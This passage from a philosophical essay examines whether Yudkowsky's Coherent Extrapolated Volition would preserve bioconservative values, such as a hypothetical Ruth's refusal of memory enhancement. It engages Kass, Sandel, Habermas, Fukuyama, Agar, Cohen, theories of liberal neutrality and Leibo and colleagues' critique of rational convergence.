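In 2004, he had described using more neurons as a "straightforward" change to existing mental processes, but by 2009 he evidently thought such changes could easily go wrong. He was warning about the danger of making the changes, not questioning whether people would want the result. Ruth's exaggerated fear of the treatment is also about danger, and it would disappear if a machine made the treatment safe, but she would still wish to share her relatives' limits.

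### The interview that Torres quotes

Yudkowsky's bluntest remarks about unenhanced people come from an interview quoted in Torres's Truthdig article on Yudkowsky's supposed plans for our species. Yudkowsky made them in early 2023, in a question-and-answer session after his appearance on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. According to *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, the host Ryan Sean Adams ended by asking him to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years, coexisting with a superintelligence, and to explain how it had happened. Yudkowsky rejected the word "coexistence". He predicted that if there was "a glorious transhumanist future", people had learned to control what superintelligences want, and the superintelligences were being quite nice to the humans.

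He then said he had "basic moral questions" about whether it is ethical to have human children if one could have transhuman children instead. He wondered whether the humans in this future would be people alive today who had wanted eternal youth but no "brain upgrades", and said he could see the case for letting an existing person make that choice. But he compared deliberately having an unenhanced child to having a "very crippled child" when one could just as easily have one who was not. He asked whether present-day humans are "kind of too sad in some ways". He also described a happy future of "beings of light" having fun inside a computer powered by the Sun.

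Truthdig includes both halves of the remark about refusing upgrades, but it leaves out his statement that he has friends who "disagree with me so much about this point", so readers don't learn that he knew people close to him would answer differently. It also quotes his claim that everyone who had been in the field for a long time was fighting for this future, without his qualification that this was maybe not literally everyone, but "the whole old crew". That cut makes the shared hope look slightly more universal than he claimed, although the omitted words confirm that he thought most of the early group shared it.

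Torres reads another line, about clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park, as a suggestion that our species should be eliminated. In the transcript, Yudkowsky introduces it with "Maybe there's enough real sentiment in people", so he seems to be guessing that people might care enough about the Earth to preserve it. He doesn't say that anyone would die, but he also doesn't say that anyone could stay, and a community like Ruth's might not want to leave.

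These remarks are strong evidence of what Yudkowsky hopes for, but weaker evidence of what he expected CEV to produce when he designed it in 2004. At that time he even defended the ordinary course of childhood. He wrote that an AI that served each infant's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into an "autistic super-infant", because a six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult. He thought that wrenching infants off their course to humanness would be like "following philosophy off a cliff". The passages don't contradict each other, because in 2004 he was comparing human children with something stranger, not with improved children, but by 2023 he was worried about children being only human.

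One half of the 2023 remark also protects Ruth much more than the other. He is prepared to respect the refusal of someone who has already accepted eternal youth and turned down only the brain upgrades, but Ruth may want to grow old with her relatives. And if idealized people shared his doubts about having human children strongly enough for CEV to act on them, Ruth might keep her own memory as it is but be unable to raise a daughter who forgets things too, in which case her way of life would last only as long as the people who had already chosen it.

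## Bioconservative values that idealization may discard

Ruth refuses the treatment only for herself, but bioconservatives make broader claims. Leon Kass, Michael Sandel, Jürgen Habermas, Francis Fukuyama and Nicholas Agar each name something valuable that enhancement could destroy. G. A. Cohen, who was not writing about enhancement, argued for keeping valuable things that already exist even when better ones could replace them. None of these arguments is about CEV, so their application to CEV here is a reconstruction.

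Yudkowsky's general reply to all of them is that CEV extrapolates the whole psychology people use to make decisions, including everything they think about morality, bioconservative thoughts included. If an attachment to human limits is well founded, people who knew more and thought longer would still have it, and the machine would respect it. He lists "shared warmth and togetherness" among the things he wants CEV to defend. On this view, people lose only the values they would give up on reflection. But a step in the extrapolation could remove a value without showing that anything was wrong with it.

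### Repugnance as muddle

Kass, a physician who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, made his best-known argument in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. Commonweal notes that he grants that repugnance by itself is "not an argument". But in crucial cases he considers it "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason can't fully put into words. His examples, quoted by Econlib (2009), include eating human flesh and father-daughter incest, even with consent. Kass denies that horror at these acts is suspect just because most people would struggle to give an equally strong argument against them.

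Kass later tried to explain part of his unease about enhancement in an essay that Roache and Savulescu (2016) quote in *Enhancing Conservatism*. He objects that biotechnology changes people by means they can't understand from their own experience. A singer who practises, for example, can follow how the work improves her voice. If a drug improved it, she couldn't follow how, and on Kass's view she would not really experience the improvement as hers.

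CEV could discard repugnance by treating it as muddle, Yudkowsky's term for self-contradiction. Suppose a man believes that nothing is wrong unless it harms someone. He agrees that a particular cloned child would come to no harm, yet he finds the cloning abhorrent. His principle and his revulsion conflict, and under Yudkowsky's rules muddled opposition loses strength. Yudkowsky also contemplates extrapolating to medium distance "even against the force of muddled short-distance opposition". The conflict doesn't show which side is mistaken, since the man could equally well give up his principle. Settling such conflicts in favour of whatever people can state clearly would presuppose that Kass is wrong.

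The 2004 paper gives repugnance more protection than this suggests. To people who fear what CEV might do, Yudkowsky replies that extrapolation works through the part of them that looks at the imagined outcome and says "Yuck", so their disgust is an input to the process. A steady, consistent revulsion also isn't muddled just because the person can't explain it. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to "listen carefully for 'no'", so a minority with a firm revulsion might stop the machine from acting, although that rule is one of those he later made optional.

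Roache and Savulescu doubt that repugnance deserves so much weight. People's intuitions conflict, so something other than intuition has to settle who is right. Intuitions also change. Raymond Vande Wiele opposed in vitro fertilization so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but a decade later he co-directed a clinic that offered it. Kass himself complains that people have been "softened up" to the idea of cloning. Roache and Savulescu answer that people would probably get used to enhancement even if it were wrong, so whether it is right can't depend on how people feel about it.

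They are right about raw feelings, but the point applies just as much to losing a feeling. If a simulated person stops minding something after fifty more years of life, she may have learned that it is harmless, or she may only have got used to it. Yudkowsky's procedure would have to distinguish these cases before it could treat her new attitude as wiser.

### Acceptance as ignorance

Sandel, a political philosopher, argues in *The Case against Perfection* (2004) that enhancement expresses a drive to master human nature, which leaves no room for appreciating life as a gift. He thinks parents, for example, should be open to "the unbidden" by welcoming children they did not design. He also thinks people share their good fortune more readily when they recognize that they did not earn all their talents.

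He illustrates this with health insurance. People pool their risks because nobody knows who will fall ill. If a genetic test could reliably predict everyone's medical future, those with good results would leave the pool and stop sharing the others' costs.

The clause "knew more" could discard this value if the machine treated talk of gifts as a factual mistake, because genes are shuffled by chance and nobody gives them to anyone. Sandel answers that people speak of an athlete's gift without assuming that it came from God. They could therefore learn all about genetics and still be grateful for abilities they did nothing to earn.

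The other way is harder to answer. A simulated person with all the machine's information may be able to foresee how each possible child would turn out and who will fall ill, so very little is unbidden for her. Like the people with good test results, she might see no point in accepting whatever chance brings. But a real parent who accepts it isn't making a mistake, because she doesn't know the future and acceptance is her way of living with that uncertainty. An adviser like Railton's, who considers what to want in the real person's circumstances, could still recommend acceptance, though CEV's wording doesn't require the simulated person to take those circumstances into account in this way.

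Roache and Savulescu ask whether enhancement has to threaten such values. They imagine a technology that gives people more of whatever bioconservatives want to protect, such as wisdom, humility and an appreciation of giftedness. When Roache put a similar idea to Sandel in conversation, he doubted that it was possible. She and Savulescu suppose that it is, and look for objections that even people who favour enhancement could take seriously.

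One worry about enhancement is that people might come to see each other as collections of abilities to be improved. Something like this already happens to disabled people when others define them by their disabilities. Another worry is that a popular enhancement might make people too similar, and Mill argued that a society without original people stagnates. A useful trait can also stop being useful when too many people have it. Aggression, for example, benefits a person only while most other people are peaceful. Roache and Savulescu think these worries justify caution but not an outright ban.

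These concerns are more likely to survive extrapolation than reverence for the given, because people can share them without being conservatives, and CEV acts only on widely shared wishes. The worry about similarity also applies to the procedure. If the machine gives every simulated person the same knowledge and the same kind of extra ability before comparing their wishes, it may lose some of the variety of outlook that Mill valued.

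### Children, equality and the human species

Habermas, a German social philosopher, is mainly concerned with parents who choose their children's genes. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that such choices would damage what he calls the ethical self-understanding of the species. People regard themselves as in charge of their own lives, and as the equals of those who came before them, partly because nobody designed them. Parents shape children through upbringing too, but a teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject it, which she can't do with a genetic programme. Habermas allows parents and doctors to presume a future child's consent only when they are preventing extreme harms that everyone would want to avoid.

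CEV extends presumed consent much further. Suppose the machine calculated that improved parents would want children with exceptional memories, and that these children would later approve. Habermas could object that the children's approval would partly result from the choice they were approving. The mistake would be to substitute predicted agreement for actual agreement. The clause "had grown up farther together" doesn't remove the difficulty, because it adds only a simulated conversation, and Habermas thinks people should test their norms in real discussion with those affected.

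Habermas might still accept the procedure's result. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave them to decide their own future. If so, parents and children would go on arguing as they do now. He would then depend on the extrapolation to protect a value that the method sets aside.

For Fukuyama, the main danger is to equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that all human beings deserve equal respect because they share an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X". He admits that he can't define it simply. It depends on how features such as reason, language and emotion combine in a whole human being, rather than on any one of them. In a 2004 *Foreign Policy* essay on transhumanism, he warned that our good and bad traits are closely connected, and suggested that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

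The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with traits one at a time. Once the machine had reduced Fred's hatred of Steve, Fukuyama would ask what else had changed in Fred. If his hatred was connected to his loyalty to his friends, the calmer Fred might care less about them and not notice the loss. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan's reply that there is nothing wrong with changing the bad parts of human nature if we can do so without endangering the good ones. That seems right, but Fukuyama doubts that we can.

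CEV treats people equally at the start. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes giving extra weight to wiser people's volitions because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". But he accepts that a large majority of extrapolated volitions might vote to disenfranchise the rest. Unenhanced people would therefore keep their equal say only as long as people's combined extrapolated wishes supported it.

### Attachments and better substitutes

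Agar rejects only *radical* enhancement, which he defines (as quoted by Blackford) as raising abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". He would accept making someone as fast as Usain Bolt, but not as fast as a cheetah. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies 2016) explains his reason with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which emotionless "pod people" replace humans. Pod people are content, and Agar doesn't think being one is objectively bad. But he thinks a human would be making a mistake to become one, because people have reason to protect what they value now, even if they wouldn't miss it afterwards.

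His most persuasive example is a couple. If one of them greatly increases her intelligence, she may find their shared interests too simple, and the relationship may become more like one between an adult and a child. If both do, their new interests may diverge.

Extra neurons would change the simulated person in this way. Yudkowsky says that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The comparison makes the change look harmless, because adults don't usually regret that they no longer care about their toys. But Agar thinks growing up is worth its losses because it leads to a long period in which people's interests are fairly stable. A child would be unwise to take a pill that kept her a child forever. It doesn't follow that an adult should give up her mature attachments for another stage of growth, particularly if there will always be a further stage.

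Davies doubts some of Agar's predictions. Someone who outgrows Bach will probably still love music, so a couple who met through music may continue to share it. Very intelligent people also enjoy simple things, and an unequal couple could still share food, sex, sport, travel and conversation. Davies compares endless improvement to walking along an infinite beach that always gets slightly better. Some walkers may never stop, but most can decide they have gone far enough and sit down.

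Still, Davies finds the worry about relationships plausible for radical increases in intelligence, which could alter people's love for their partners, but not for treatments that stop ageing. Agar predicts that people who could live for many centuries would become too afraid of accidents to go to the cinema with their partners. Davies replies that people rarely weigh small risks so carefully. Even if they did, they would still love their partners and so have a reason to overcome the fear.

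Davies also improves the argument by basing it on personal values instead of human ones. He describes a young radical who fears that she will become a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is human, but she still has reason to resist the change. Her case is awkward for CEV because fifty more years of simulated life might make her a capitalist, which is not the person she wishes she were. The 2004 paper doesn't settle which of these two versions of her should prevail.

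Extrapolating in small steps would not necessarily help. In another of Davies's examples, a couple in love go into politics, and their marriage slowly becomes an arrangement for impressing voters. They never regret the change, and they look back on their love as naive. Yet if they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to avoid it. A machine that extrapolated the couple gradually, and found each new version content with the last change, would miss what they had lost.

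Blackford objects that human values need not include remaining human, since people may naturally resent their limits. This is a good objection to any claim that everyone shares Agar's preference. But Blackford agrees with Agar that people facing radical enhancement may have to choose by their current values, whereas CEV relies on the values they would have after the change.

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), Cohen argues that if something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it even if destroying it would let us make something better. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's mind changing. For example, we should not smash a beautiful statue to make a slightly more beautiful one from the pieces. Similarly, someone who left their friends whenever they met a kinder or funnier person would hardly understand friendship. A large enough gain can still outweigh the reason to keep what exists.

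A variation on the story of Fred and the diamond shows how extrapolation could lose this kind of value. Suppose Fred had asked for box A because his mother made it. A machine that recorded his wish as "a well-made wooden box" could give him box B because it fit that description better, and he would lose the only thing he wanted. The same could happen to wishes about particular people and places if the machine recorded them as wishes for companionship or beauty in general.

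This would fail to follow CEV, since Fred's wish really is about his mother's box. Davies reports Cohen's view that every sane person has something of this conservative disposition. If so, an accurate extrapolation would find it in nearly everybody. The disposition could still disappear if, as Agar worries, extra ability made people care more about the general good than about the particular thing.

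### America in 1800 and in 2000

If the result of CEV horrified a bioconservative, Yudkowsky would not necessarily conclude that it had failed. When he discusses whether the programmers should look at the outcome before they let the machine act, he asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He concludes that something about the far future will horrify us too, and adds, "It is guaranteed because things will get better." His examples of what might shock us include the end of private property, legal rape, and a world in which everyone has been "uploaded whether they like it or not", meaning that their minds have been transferred to computers.

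The comparison supports the modest conclusion that one shock isn't enough to condemn a future, since even a very good one would probably contain something that shocked us. But if every good future were guaranteed to contain something horrifying, horror would be evidence that a future was good. Suppose the Last Judge initially thinks that a good and a bad future are equally likely, and that nine in ten bad futures would also be horrifying. On seeing something horrifying, the Judge should raise the probability that the future is good from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. If nothing was horrifying, the Judge would have to conclude that the future was bad. A bioconservative's objection to something would then count slightly in its favour.

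Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion, and he takes seriously both the case for a Last Judge and the case for trusting the procedure. But elsewhere he says of CEV that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Future people's horror at an outcome would thus count against it, while he has already explained why we should expect present people to be horrified.

His choice of dates also matters, because an abolitionist who saw the Nazi death camps of 1943 would have been horrified too, and would have been right. We approve of much that has changed since 1800 partly because those changes made us who we are, and people in a worse society might approve of their own history for the same reason.

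Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, disputes the assumption that history is a record of improvement. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, summarizes the paper as their own work, so "Verdoux" appears to be a pen name of Torres, who later co-wrote the TESCREAL critique. The paper argues that transhumanists tend to count the problems technology solves and overlook the ones it creates. For example, tiny robots that protected us from other tiny robots would look like a great advance, but they would only make us about as safe as we were before either existed. Torres also cites anthropologists' evidence that many people before farming lived fairly healthy, equal and leisurely lives.

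Verdoux adds that the dangers are growing. Bostrom lists 23 kinds of catastrophe that could end or permanently cripple intelligent life from Earth, and only one or two of them existed before 1945. Four of the 23 are catch-all categories for the unforeseen, so the exact increase means little, but nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are real new dangers.

Applied to the comparison between 1800 and 2000, this criticism would add the harms done by new technology. The abolition of slavery was an enormous gain, but the cotton gin, invented in 1793, had helped slavery spread. An American from 1800 might reasonably be more frightened by nuclear missiles than by music videos.

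The criticism weakens any claim that things are guaranteed to get better. It is less effective against the claim that moral views have improved, because Verdoux's evidence is mostly about health, leisure and danger. It also isn't an argument against enhancement, which Verdoux considers the safest available route into the future. Many transhumanists would deny that they believe in guaranteed progress. Yudkowsky expected careless AI research to kill everyone, and Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* calls progress possible and desirable but not inevitable. However, the transhumanist James Hughes admitted in 2010 that the movement was torn between faith in inevitable progress and awareness of the risks.

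Conservatives have an answer to his question of whether the past should have a veto over the future. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, thought that inherited institutions contained the wisdom of many generations. CEV extrapolates only the wishes of living people, so the wisdom of the dead would count only as far as the living had absorbed it. Roache and Savulescu reply that this inheritance is full of disagreement and includes the desire to improve human abilities. They also say that a person who treats the present as ideal may just have a status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever already exists.

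A Last Judge can't tell which horrors to trust from Burke's respect for the past or Yudkowsky's confidence in the future. It would help to look at what each horror rests on. Horror at interracial marriage depended heavily on false beliefs about black people, which "knew more" would correct. It was also directed at couples who wanted to marry, whereas the people in the forced uploading scene are refusing. Horror on behalf of people who object is much harder to dismiss as parochial than horror at what willing people do.

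But consent can't be the only test. Kass fears something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where conditioning and drugs keep almost everyone content and few object. To judge that case, we would have to ask whether its inhabitants would approve of their lives no matter how bad those lives were. If they would, their approval is no evidence that their lives are good, and an outsider's horror may be the better guide. The same question applies to the simulated people in CEV, whose approval of enhancement might be a standpoint effect.

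### What Ruth's extrapolation would keep

Each of these arguments could add to Ruth's reasons for refusing the treatment. Whether her extrapolation kept that refusal would depend on how the machine carried out a particular step.

| View | What Ruth might value | When her extrapolation would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Kass | Her unexplained unease about the treatment | It is steady, and the machine doesn't treat it as muddle |
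| Sandel | Accepting the memory she was born with | Her simulated self judges as someone who can't foresee her life |
| Habermas | Having a daughter whom nobody designed | The machine doesn't treat the daughter's predicted approval as consent |
| Fukuyama | Being the equal of enhanced people | Enough people's extrapolated wishes support equal standing |
| Agar | Caring about her relatives as she does now | Extra ability doesn't change what she cares about |
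| Cohen | These particular relatives | The machine doesn't accept equally good company as a substitute |

The replies protect some of these things better than others. If Davies is right, a cleverer Ruth would probably still love her sister and enjoy eating and talking with her, but she would be less likely to keep valuing her sister's reminders. Roache and Savulescu would take seriously her wish that people not see her as just a poor memory to be repaired. They would not accept her unease as a sufficient reason in itself, but they would not force the treatment on her either.

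Ruth could still lose what she wanted even if her extrapolation kept everything in the table. Suppose her relatives all decided to take the treatment once they understood it. She would be free to refuse, and she might have the same sister, the same standing and a daughter with an ordinary memory. But her relatives would no longer forget what she forgets. Cohen's argument gives them a reason to hesitate before ending a way of life they share with her, though it doesn't give her a veto.

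## What it would mean for an idealization to be neutral

Bioconservatives and transhumanists might both accept a machine's conclusion about enhancement if the procedure that produced it favoured neither side. Political philosophers have long debated whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, such as a religious vocation or a career in business. They use "neutral" in several senses, and CEV could be neutral in one sense but not in another.

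### Aim, justification and effect

John Rawls distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Will Kymlicka, in *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989), distinguishes a policy's effects from its justification. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), defines neutrality of aim, justification and effect. A state violates neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy to make some idea of the good life more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason for the policy depends on a judgment about how good a way of life is. It violates neutrality of effect if the policy is likely to help some ways of life more than others, compared with a suitable baseline.

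Patten gives the example of an established church. Suppose legislators have no view on whether the majority's religion is true, but give it official status because they expect more people to respect the state as a result. Their aim and justification both seem neutral, yet the policy helps that religion at the expense of the others.

For enhancement, the three standards become:

- Aim: nobody designed the procedure to get people enhanced, or to prevent it.
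- Justification: its designers can defend every step without assuming that enhancement is good or bad.
- Effect: the procedure makes people neither more nor less likely to choose enhancement.

Yudkowsky claims neutrality of aim. He writes that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and calls CEV his attempt "not to be a jerk". The 2004 text supports this claim, since he hoped that people would stop ageing but didn't make this one of the machine's goals. But neutrality of aim is hard to check, because nobody can inspect a designer's motives and the designer may have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives this difficulty as one reason some defenders of a neutral state now look at the justifications officials give in public instead of their aims.

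Some of CEV's clauses meet the standard of justification. A designer could defend "knew more" to Ruth by pointing to her mistake about the treatment's danger, and "were more the people we wished we were" by pointing to her own ideals. The designer could defend added neurons neutrally only to the extent that they help her picture the life she is choosing or refusing. Beyond that, the designer would have to claim that a cleverer person is a better judge simply because she is cleverer, which comes close to assuming that enhancement is good.

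The designer could also appeal to social benefits, as the legislators do. Yudkowsky expects faster thinking to bring people closer to agreement, and people can value agreement whatever they think of enhancement. But adding neurons for that reason would resemble establishing a church, because the designer would officially favor one side's ideal for its social benefits. CEV could meet the standard of justification only if it limited added ability, which the 2004 version does not do.

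Robin Hanson was right that wanting a fair procedure is itself one of Yudkowsky's preferences, but neutrality doesn't have to rest on neutral reasons. In Patten's example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. He thinks states should be neutral because people deserve a fair opportunity for self-determination, and he doesn't claim that this value is neutral. Yudkowsky could say something similar, since he wants to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. But Patten uses "self-determination" to mean pursuing the idea of a good life that a person actually holds. The actual Ruth wants to share her relatives' limits, so self-determination doesn't justify a machine that acts on what a simulated Ruth wants instead.

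### Why equal effects are probably out of reach

Rawls thought that even a just constitution was bound to influence which ways of life last and gain followers, and that trying to counteract this was futile. Kymlicka points out that civil liberties also affect ways of life unequally, because those that attract few volunteers tend to shrink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, although Steven Wall has argued that they dismiss it too quickly.

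It is hard to choose a baseline for judging whether an idealization is neutral. Suppose that 60 people in 100 would now refuse an enhancement treatment and 40 would accept it. Twenty of the refusers overestimate its danger and five of the accepters underestimate it, and all 25 would change their minds if they knew the facts. Once the procedure corrects these errors, 45 people refuse and 55 accept. Enhancement is now more popular than it was, though the procedure has only told people the truth. Keeping the original split would require leaving some people misinformed.

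The baseline could instead be what people would want after every improvement in the procedure. Then the procedure would be neutral by definition, so even an unlimited supply of neurons couldn't count as a bias. A more sensible baseline is what people would want if they were well informed but no cleverer. A transhumanist would object that this favours refusal, because Ruth may not be able to imagine what she would gain. The choice of baseline depends on which improvements should count, which is what the two sides disagree about.

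Patten proposes a different standard, neutrality of treatment, under which a state must give rival ways of life equal help or hindrance. This explains what is wrong with the established church even when the legislators' reasons are neutral. By analogy, a procedure should treat different ideas of what improves a person fairly. CEV does poorly by this standard. It gives everyone more knowledge and faster thought, whether or not they admire quick thinking, but makes most other kinds of growth depend on the person's wishes.

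### Advice for al-Qaeda programmers

Yudkowsky's test of fairness is to follow the advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. In his story, the programmers hold al-Qaeda's moral views, including that women should be subordinate to men, but they are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. One of them suggests asking what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, and then following it themselves.

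A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. Another objects that he would never take this advice. They need something general enough to correct fundamental errors that a person doesn't know he is making, since they may be making such errors too.

Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more, thought faster and met CEV's other conditions, rather than trust his present self. They couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, so they would ask him to include the whole world. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want the extrapolation to go far enough that everyone would, they expect, see the light of Islam.

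The test rules out either side's creed as a target, because the other side would not accept it, and rules out a direct instruction to enhance everyone for the same reason. It also rules out less obvious favouritism. Yudkowsky says that if programmers told the machine to find wise leaders by the programmers' own criteria, they would be taking over the world "by proxy". He applies a similar rule to an imaginary man called Dennis, who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky will listen to anyone's advice about what the machine should do, but will first delete the adviser's own name from it.

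However, the test reveals only what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky's terrorists have studied evolutionary psychology and Bayesian decision theory, a mathematical account of how to update beliefs on evidence and choose under uncertainty. They disagree with him about God but largely agree with him about what makes someone a good thinker, so each side is content for the machine to consult a faster and better-informed version of the other. If both sides admire intelligence too much, the test will not reveal it.

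Suppose he asked Ruth's relatives instead. They might advise him not to assume that becoming much cleverer than they are would make him a better judge of how they should live. He could reply that the test is meant for people who might build a superintelligence, but he wants CEV to be fair to all humankind, and most people are not programmers. To find out whether people with other values would have chosen the same improvements, he would need advisers who disagree with him about the value of intelligence as well as about religion.

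*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) overstates the story's claim. It describes both sides as ending up endorsing "a single coherent extrapolated volition of humankind". In Yudkowsky's text, they agree on a procedure, while the terrorists still hope that it will favour Islam. Yudkowsky asks whether AI projects that share this moral caution would have anything left to fight over, and answers, "I honestly don't know."

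### Three ways of growing wiser

One online discussion of CEV shows how people's training can shape their idea of wisdom. A participant wrote that if someone told him not to try to solve death, he would send them to LessWrong, explain the techniques of rationality, and ask again once they had become good enough at using them. He added that an AI could save time by simulating all this. Another participant replied that someone else would send the person to church, and that the AI would have to choose a direction without any judgment of its own. Someone accepted this in a further reply, but couldn't imagine anyone who understood both the methods of rationality and the church's teachings still sending people to church.

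That prediction may be right, but it comes from someone who already admires one of the two kinds of training. The same reply suggested that the AI could let people try both. But the order might affect what they learn, and the AI would still have to decide how long each should last.

CEV's clauses about knowledge and thinking describe growing wiser mainly as gaining information and processing power. Growing wiser this way would end Ruth's exaggerated fear, and the added ability might also end her attachment to shared limits. Her answer could differ if she grew wiser in another way.

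The *Rule of Saint Benedict*, written in the sixth century, sets out a religious training for monks. A novice promises to stay in one community, obey its abbot and reform his way of life. He tries to climb twelve steps of humility and learns to bear other people's weaknesses of body and character patiently. Suppose Ruth spent twenty years in a convent that followed this rule. She could learn how dangerous the treatment really is there as well as anywhere, but the training would probably strengthen her wish to need other people and have them need her. She might still accept the treatment if her abbess asked her to, perhaps so that she could run the infirmary, but she would be acting out of obedience and might still prefer her old memory.

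Confucian thinkers describe moral cultivation as something people do within a tradition, largely through ritual and their duties to particular people, especially their parents. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that he set his heart on learning at fifteen but could follow his heart's desires without doing wrong only at seventy. If Ruth grew wiser in this way, she would ask what a good daughter and sister would do. She might take the treatment if her ageing mother needed someone who never forgot a dose of medicine. If the treatment would only distance her from her family, she would probably refuse.

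More processing power might help Ruth plan her mother's care, but it would do little to make her a good daughter. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, which takes long experience. Yudkowsky's fifty extra years of growing up would give Ruth experience, but its value would depend on how she spent those years.

Each of these Ruths would probably approve of the training that had formed her, so we can't use her approval to decide which training the machine should have used. To solve this, Yudkowsky asks how she would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. This treats knowledge and speed as common ground from which she can judge other kinds of growth. Knowledge suits that role well, since an abbess or a Confucian teacher would also want to know the treatment's true danger, but neither has the same reason to want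 Ruth to have extra neurons.

On religious questions, people disagree even about what counts as knowledge. Yudkowsky assures readers that if the Pnakotic Manuscripts, ancient texts invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, are truly the source of all goodness, "you're covered". But the machine would first have to recognize that they are. He expects the machine to answer questions of fact with "simple Bayesian intelligence", whereas many believers rely on scripture or the authority of a church. In his own example, Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. The extrapolation discards the celestial beings as a myth but keeps his wish to be free of hatred. That is right if they are a myth, but a believer may not accept the machine's way of finding out.

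### Thick moralities and the hidden goal

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give a broader reason to doubt that the machine could find common ground. They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick and thin morality. A thick morality is a particular community's detailed code, including its ideas of honour, duty or piety. A thin morality consists of abstract principles, such as fairness, that people everywhere might share.

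Leibo and colleagues reject the view that every culture builds its thick morality on the same thin core. They argue that people learn their community's morality as a whole and can feel as strongly about its local rules as about those other cultures share, and that they can't easily tell the two kinds apart. They therefore object to looking for a common goal hidden beneath people's disagreements, an idea they say CEV expresses in "perhaps its most perfect form".

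If they are right, Ruth may be unable to tell whether her attachment to shared limits is a local custom or something most people would feel. The same may have been true of Yudkowsky's admiration for intelligence, which he may not have been able to identify as common among people or typical of Extropians. That would explain how he could add the clause about neurons without meaning to favour anyone.

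In a second paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), the group calls the assumption it rejects the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". According to this axiom, rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs and values. The group compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers can replace Euclid's axiom and get a consistent geometry of a sphere, and researchers can likewise work on AI safety without assuming that people would converge.

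They have two main reasons for doing without the axiom. The first is that deep disagreements seem to persist despite education, information and time to think. For example, Christians believe that each person has a soul, while Buddhists deny it. Some people think a fair division gives everyone an equal share, while others would divide by need, effort or rank.

Leibo and colleagues also argue that people disagree about what makes an argument good. A community may trust experiments, logical deduction, sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or consensus reached through discussion. A machine can't settle disagreements between such communities just by reasoning better, because the communities disagree about what better reasoning is. They fear that putting a single vision into practice would become coercive, because people who didn't fit it would lose their standing. That could happen to Ruth if the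 machine treated her refusal as a mistake that a wiser Ruth would not make. Leibo and colleagues would rather let communities shape the AI systems they use and have institutions manage the conflicts.

The argument about standards of reasoning is the stronger of the two. Real people's disagreements are limited evidence about idealized people, since nobody has had as much time and information as CEV would simulate. But more time and information wouldn't show which standard of reasoning to use, because people would already need a standard to judge what they had learned.

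Leibo and colleagues are too sceptical when they decline to assume convergence on any kind of question, including questions of fact. Suppose Ruth thinks the treatment kills one patient in a hundred, and it actually kills one in a hundred thousand. She is wrong by the standards of any community that records deaths, and she would want to know. Leibo and colleagues concede some of this later in the paper, where they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

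### If humanity wants nothing coherent

A defender of CEV can answer that the proposal doesn't depend on the axiom. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of morality. He says the procedure doesn't force people's wishes to cohere, and the machine might find that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he says, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

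Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that a successful extrapolation wouldn't require everyone to agree about everything. If two people each want an apple and there are two apples, their wishes don't conflict. With enough resources, Ruth's community and a city of posthumans could live side by side. But Ruth wants to go on sharing her relatives' limits, and no amount of resources will satisfy that wish if her relatives want to leave for the city.

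This reply answers the charge that CEV assumes everyone would agree. It doesn't answer the argument about standards of reasoning, because the machine checks for agreement only after it has improved everyone according to one account of wisdom. If every simulated person wanted enhancement after training like LessWrong's, the same people might have wanted something else after twenty years in a convent.

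Yudkowsky also gives the machine ways to avoid an empty result. He would accept a rule that extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere, as long as their more distant selves don't object. If that fails, the machine tries the steps in a different order before stopping.

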